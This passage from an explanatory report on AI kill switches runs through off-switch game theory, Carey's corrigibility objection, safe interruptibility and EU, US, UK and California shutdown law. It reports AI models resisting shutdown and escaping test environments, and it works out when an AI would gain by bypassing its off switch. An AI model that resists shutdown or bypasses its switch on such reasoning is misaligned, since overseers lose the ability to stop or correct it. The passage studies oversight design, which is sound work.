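The company may have options between running the model and turning it off. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a kill switch to Hall as a collection of actions that can stop, isolate or "safely degrade" a system. The company could stop the model from using tools but still let it answer questions. The hospital's message sorting would continue, but no agent could place orders or change files. A hospital can prepare for either outcome by cutting off its own access to the model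 for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with extra nurses on duty, to see what stops working.

### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the AI doesn't interfere with the switch. In tests, models have acted to avoid being shut down, and Somani and colleagues list self-preservation as a warning sign. Axios reported that in 2026, AI agents also escaped the controls meant to contain them.

An AI could resist shutdown without fearing death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while it is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalizes earlier results on this problem to a broad class of agents that simply maximize expected reward.

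*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an AI would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, the AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch the AI off. The AI aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the waterworks' AI considers draining the hilltop tank tonight for cleaning. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the town and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, because firefighters may need the water. The operator knows whether they will. The three choices have these expected values:

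- Acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off: 0.
- Deferring to the operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to the operator is best because the operator allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The AI has no reason to disable the switch, since the operator uses it only when the plan would do harm. It also has no reason to switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any such action. If U is the action's value to the human, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is the smaller of

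E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0).

The first term, 6 here, is what the AI would lose by switching off instead of deferring. The second, 8 here, is what it would lose by acting immediately. The advantage of deferring is the smaller of the two, 6, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

### When the human makes mistakes

The result changes if the operator sometimes makes the wrong choice. Suppose the operator is wrong with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off only if e is below 43%. An AI that is more confident in its plan tolerates fewer mistakes:

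| Chance the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the operator is always right | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the last row, an operator who is right 95% of the time isn't reliable enough, and the AI estimates that it would do better to bypass the switch. Sometimes that is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the AI might misjudge which operators are too unreliable to be given an off switch.

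Making the AI less certain strengthens its incentive to defer but also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error and found that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

The basic result also assumes that the human and the AI play the game only once, that asking the human carries no penalty, and that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about the plan's value. If the AI had other sources, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

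*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an analysis posted online, relaxed some of these assumptions. If the game has 100 rounds and the human orders a shutdown in the first, the AI may do better by staying on and proposing a different action in the second. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this case, because a shutdown order then means that no other action is worth trying. If each question carries a penalty, the AI will sometimes act without asking. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a similar AI obeys shutdown orders under four conditions. Two of the conditions are that the human never orders an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the human has observed. The second would not hold if an operator smelled chlorine that the sensors had missed.

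### Carey's objection and the reply

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a human wants by interacting with them. Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an AI built this way may ignore a shutdown order if its programmers have made a mistake.

In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus should be, so that the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. Whatever the human says, the faulty AI expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it never chooses the safe one and has no incentive to obey a shutdown order.

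The fault and the disaster coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the human would be better off without the AI. If the AI instead has to shut down when told to, whatever it calculates, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI heads for the risky one. This earns 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

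The forced shutdown fails if the AI can bypass the button. Carey considered rewarding the AI for accepting a shutdown, but a large reward would make even a working AI switch itself off. A reward that exactly matches what the AI would otherwise receive is fragile, because any small gain from avoiding the button would lead the AI to avoid it. Carey therefore recommended a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program has large errors. The AI should also have no incentive to remove the module.

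One of two answers from the framework's defenders is that the AI can check its own model. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI that infers what people want can do better than one that follows every order, as long as the people giving the orders sometimes make mistakes. But if its model leaves out something people care about, it obeys too little and can do worse. They suggested that the AI obey every order for a trial period while checking whether its model would have led it to do the same. If not, it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this helped when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when it wasn't. Carey replied that this check would miss some errors. For instance, an AI that can't distinguish two actions may believe it is copying the human perfectly while doing the wrong one.

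An adviser on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gave the other answer, that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. As far as the adviser knew, the framework's developers had never claimed that it would survive the errors Carey introduced. That is a fair defense of the theory, but people need a kill switch mainly when something has already gone wrong, so Carey's argument is the better guide to designing one. At the waterworks, the contactor in the pump's supply cable works like Carey's module, because it cuts the power whatever the AI has concluded about the operator's wishes. Staff still have to keep the AI from reaching the override channel.

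### Safe interruptibility

The off-switch game concerns a single decision. If people repeatedly interrupt an AI that learns from experience, it may also learn to avoid the situations in which they do so. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut down the robot and carry it inside, so it earns nothing.

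If we ignore the time it takes to go out, the outdoor job now earns the robot an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 it earns by staying in. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors even in dry weather, which nobody intended. A robot that could disable its button might learn to do that instead.

Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behavior instead of part of its task. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a separate "interruption policy", such as stopping all movement. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if what it learns approaches the best behavior for a world without interruptions, even though it is interrupted. Such an agent doesn't learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

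Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next. They differ in what they count as next:

| Method | What it counts as the next step | Estimated value of going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available | 1 |
| Sarsa | The action the robot actually takes, including a forced stop | 0.5 |

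With Q-learning, the robot keeps going outside because the forced stops don't affect what it learns. With Sarsa they do, so the robot stays inside, but a small change to the method makes it safely interruptible too. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealized agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, could be safely interruptible. High intelligence therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

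The proof has an awkward condition. The agent has to keep exploring, and it can't do that if people always stop it in the same place. Early in training, the button must therefore sometimes fail on purpose. One schedule that satisfies the proof makes each press work with probability

θ = 1 − c/log t,

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, a press works about 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. With c at 0.01, the figure is above 99.8% after 1,000 steps, though the agent may learn more slowly. The chance is independent at each step, so holding the button down for several steps also helps. Even so, nobody should train a real dosing controller behind a button that is designed to fail. The works could do this part of the training in a simulator.

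The method also assumes that the designers gave the agent the right reward, so it doesn't answer Carey's objection. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists agents such as Q-learners under "ignorance", because they behave as if nobody will change their behavior. The off-switch game relies on uncertainty, and rewarding an AI for accepting shutdown is an attempt to make it indifferent to being shut down.

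An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again doesn't prepare for an interruption. The works' flushing agent, for example, would have no reason to arrange for someone else to close the drain valve. The valve would therefore still need its timer, even if the agent never resisted being stopped.

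## Who may order a shutdown

If the model behind the waterworks' chlorine agent starts breaking into hospital computer systems, the company that runs the model may be slow to act or may not agree that anything is wrong. To stop the model, a government then needs the legal power to order a shutdown and someone with a working way to carry it out.

Most government powers to order an AI shutdown are still proposals. The European Union's AI Act is law, but it mainly requires a stop function for the people who run a system. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, and California's governor wants a similar power for the state. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a British minister order one.

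| Rule or proposal | Who builds the stop | Who may order it | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's developer | Staff who oversee the system | Their own judgment | At once | None needed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with the largest models | Homeland security secretary | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred | No fixed deadline | To the secretary within 48 hours, to a court within 60 days |
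| Amendment NC12 | Data center operators | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI poses a catastrophic risk | No fixed deadline | To the High Court, if ministers enforce the order themselves |
| California's proposal | AI companies | The state | An emergency | Immediately | For lawmakers to settle |

### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 covers faults and attacks, and lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust.

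The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, so it would probably cover the works' dosing AI if the town were in the EU. A button that stopped the chlorine and left the pumps running would be hard to defend as a "safe state" under Article 14. But Article 15 only suggests backup plans, and Article 14 doesn't mention a separate channel for the button, so a works could perhaps comply with a button on the same screen and network as the AI.

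These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as water supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and the company then has up to 15 working days to comply. That deadline is better suited to a badly designed product than to an emergency such as an ongoing AI attack on hospitals.

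### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill in July 2026. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off one account or all users, stop the model from running, and shut it down. CISA, which is part of the homeland security department, would write the detailed rules.

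The secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
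- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- Its developer or operator lost control of it.

The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

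The secretary couldn't act on a forecast alone, because an incident must already have occurred. But the definition of an incident is very broad. Loss of control includes any case, outside testing, in which an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include a chlorine agent that starts looking for a cheaper supplier unasked. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over something so small, but a secretary who wanted a pretext for a shutdown could easily find an incident that met the definition.

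The bill also doesn't cover some dangerous cases. In the Brown University scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and loses control of it. If the firm earns less than $500 million from the model, the secretary can't give it an order, and the developer has no switch to use. Lieu has said that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

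A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. That would be crushing for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, could pay the fine with about 15% of that money and keep operating. The attorney general could ask a court to intervene, but the shutdown would then have to wait for the court to act.

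The bill handles the side effects of a stop better. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. For example, a hospital that uses the model to sort messages would be much better off with last month's version than with no model.

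Congress has to pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, or the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without a law written for that purpose. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes a letter the Commerce Department sent on June 12 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It told the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

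The department didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the most likely basis was the rules on exporting sensitive technology, which let officials impose a license requirement by letter without public consultation. He found this argument plausible for the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. He was much less sure that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

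The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

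The order worked quickly, and on a company that had turned down an earlier request. But the company's switch was not selective enough, so an order about some users stopped the service for all of them. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, published by the British industry group NEPIC, points out that the UK lost access without warning. A law that requires companies to build a shutdown switch should therefore also require narrower ones, such as switches for a single country or capability.

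It's harder to say whether the order was justified. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to stop working with Anthropic. That looks like favoritism, but the danger could also have been real and the secretary indiscreet. Outsiders can't tell without a published standard or an independent finding. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

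### California's plan for state orders

A 2024 California bill, summarized in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to build in a way to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom has since moved towards the idea. In September 2026, he issued an executive order asking a group of experts, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down. The state published the resulting recommendations on November 18. They would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The governor's office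 cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

The requirement for verified protocols is promising, because a shutdown order is useless if the company's switch doesn't work when the order comes. However, the recommendations aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The legislature and his successor would have to decide which official gives the order, what counts as an emergency and how a company can challenge the order.

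A California order could also affect users far beyond the state, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. A hospital in Ohio could lose its model because of a decision by California officials, whom its patients can't vote out.

### Why the British government said no

The British proposal came from Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. It would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data center or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an essential network or information system was compromised, that an AI had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

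Much of the amendment deals with how the order would be carried out. Data center operators would need the equipment to carry it out, a secure channel for receiving it, and regular drills. Before restarting, they would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another, so the stop would latch. If an operator didn't comply, the government could close the premises or turn off the systems itself. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

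In September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office told reporters that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*. The government argued that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, adds that the amendment could still proceed through Parliament but was unlikely to become law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with the government that a British switch would give little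 protection against superintelligent systems built in the US.

That is a good argument against relying on a national switch to stop a model that runs abroad, but a weaker one against Sobel's amendment, which also covers data centers in Britain. If an AI in a data center near London is attacking British hospitals, turning it off could help, at least if it can't quickly restart somewhere else.

The government had also resisted singling out AI in the same bill. In a February 2026 debate on reporting incidents, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a minister said that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority. The bill does contain broad powers to direct regulated organizations for national security reasons, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. Ministers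 might be able to use these powers against a data center in an emergency, but a general power doesn't ensure that anyone has installed a shutdown switch or practised using it.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Such an agreement would address the problem of models abroad, but each country would still need a way to carry it out at home.

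### Cutting the power within the law

Colgan and colleagues' main legal finding is that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently lawfully cut power quickly to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. Disconnecting a data center from the grid is the last step in their ladder of responses. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option when companies won't act voluntarily is a court order, which could overcome a data center operator's refusal but would take time. The legal powers to make network companies disconnect an AI are untested, ill-suited to the task, or both.

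The argument concerns a middle range of cases, in which lawyers would still be asking who has the authority to act. It doesn't rely on an emergency that threatens civilization, in which officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside.

They also criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The House bill requires companies to keep a working switch and provides for audits after an order. But its orders go to AI companies, so it wouldn't help if the company had lost control and officials had to turn to a data center or a utility. Sobel's amendment handles that case better because it places the duty on whoever operates the building.

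### Company, court or minister

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies quite precisely who may order a shutdown, but it is much vaguer about when a shutdown would be justified. That vagueness matters most if the person in charge is mistaken or dishonest.

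Lawmakers can leave the decision to the company, require a judge's approval before the government acts, or let the government act and have a judge review the order afterwards. The three do well in different situations:

| | False alarm | Unwilling company | Government that abuses the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides | Quick to reverse | Nothing happens | Little to abuse |
| Judge approves first | The judge may prevent the stop | The model runs until the judge rules | Strong protection |
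| Judge reviews afterwards | The stop lasts until the review | Fast, if the order is enforceable | The damage comes before the review |

Company control has advantages because the company knows its model best, can stop it in minutes, and will want to restart it after a false alarm. But its customers and competitors give it reasons to keep the model running. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for shutdown powers, describes a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's AI. Finding the right people there and persuading them could take hours or days. Company control also protects against abuse less than it seems to, because a government without a shutdown law can use another law, as the Commerce Department did.

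US federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side, and it normally lasts no more than 14 days. The government still needs a law that entitles it to the order, and Colgan and colleagues found it uncertain whether it has one. The judge also has to understand the evidence. In June, two groups of experts disagreed about whether a flaw was trivial or could be used as a weapon, and a judge with six hours to decide might have deferred to the government.

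The choice between approval and later review depends on how long each takes. Suppose an AI that has gone wrong does damage d per hour, and stopping it costs its users s per hour. Getting approval takes w hours. A later review takes r hours to lift a false stop. If judges always reach the right answer, and a real fault takes equally long to repair whenever the stop begins, the government should act first when

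p × d × w > (1 − p) × s × r,

where p is the probability that the alarm is real. The left side is the expected damage while waiting for approval, and the right side is the expected cost of a false stop. With d at $2 million and s at $500,000, the thresholds are:

| Time to get approval | Time to lift a false stop | Act first if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 5 days | 83% |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 50% |
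| 3 days | 5 days | 29% |
| 3 days | 1 day | 8% |

If a judge is available within six hours and a mistaken shutdown takes five days to lift, as it might under the House bill, the government should usually get approval before ordering a shutdown. If approval takes three days, it should usually order the shutdown first and seek approval afterward. A country could therefore get much of the benefit of both approaches by keeping a judge on call who understands the technology.

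The formula assumes that the government is honest about p. A government that wants to punish a company can claim that p is 99%, and a company that loses a week's business may never recover that loss, even if it wins in court. Courts can take months and disagree with each other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that, in Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, while an appeals court upheld a parallel measure.

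Some protections against abuse add little delay. The law could require a second official from an independent body to approve a shutdown order. It could also make the government publish its reasons within days and apply the same test to rival models. Compensation, as in Sobel's amendment, would make a false or malicious stop expensive for the government as well as the company.

An expiry date on emergency orders would probably help most. If an order lapsed after three days unless a judge extended it, a false stop would cost at most $36 million on the figures above. Under the House bill, a company that petitioned at the 48-hour deadline could wait seven days for an answer, at a cost of $84 million. It would wait longer if it then had to go to court. The law would also have to prevent the government from reissuing the same order every three days.

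But if a shutdown order expires automatically, a dangerous model could restart just because the court was busy. When nobody reviews the order, the House bill keeps the model off (fails closed), while an order that expires lets it restart (fails open). A stop on a single account can safely fail closed, since it affects few people. For a model that a thousand hospitals use, the law could let it answer questions again after three days without a ruling, but keep it cut off from its tools until a judge decides.
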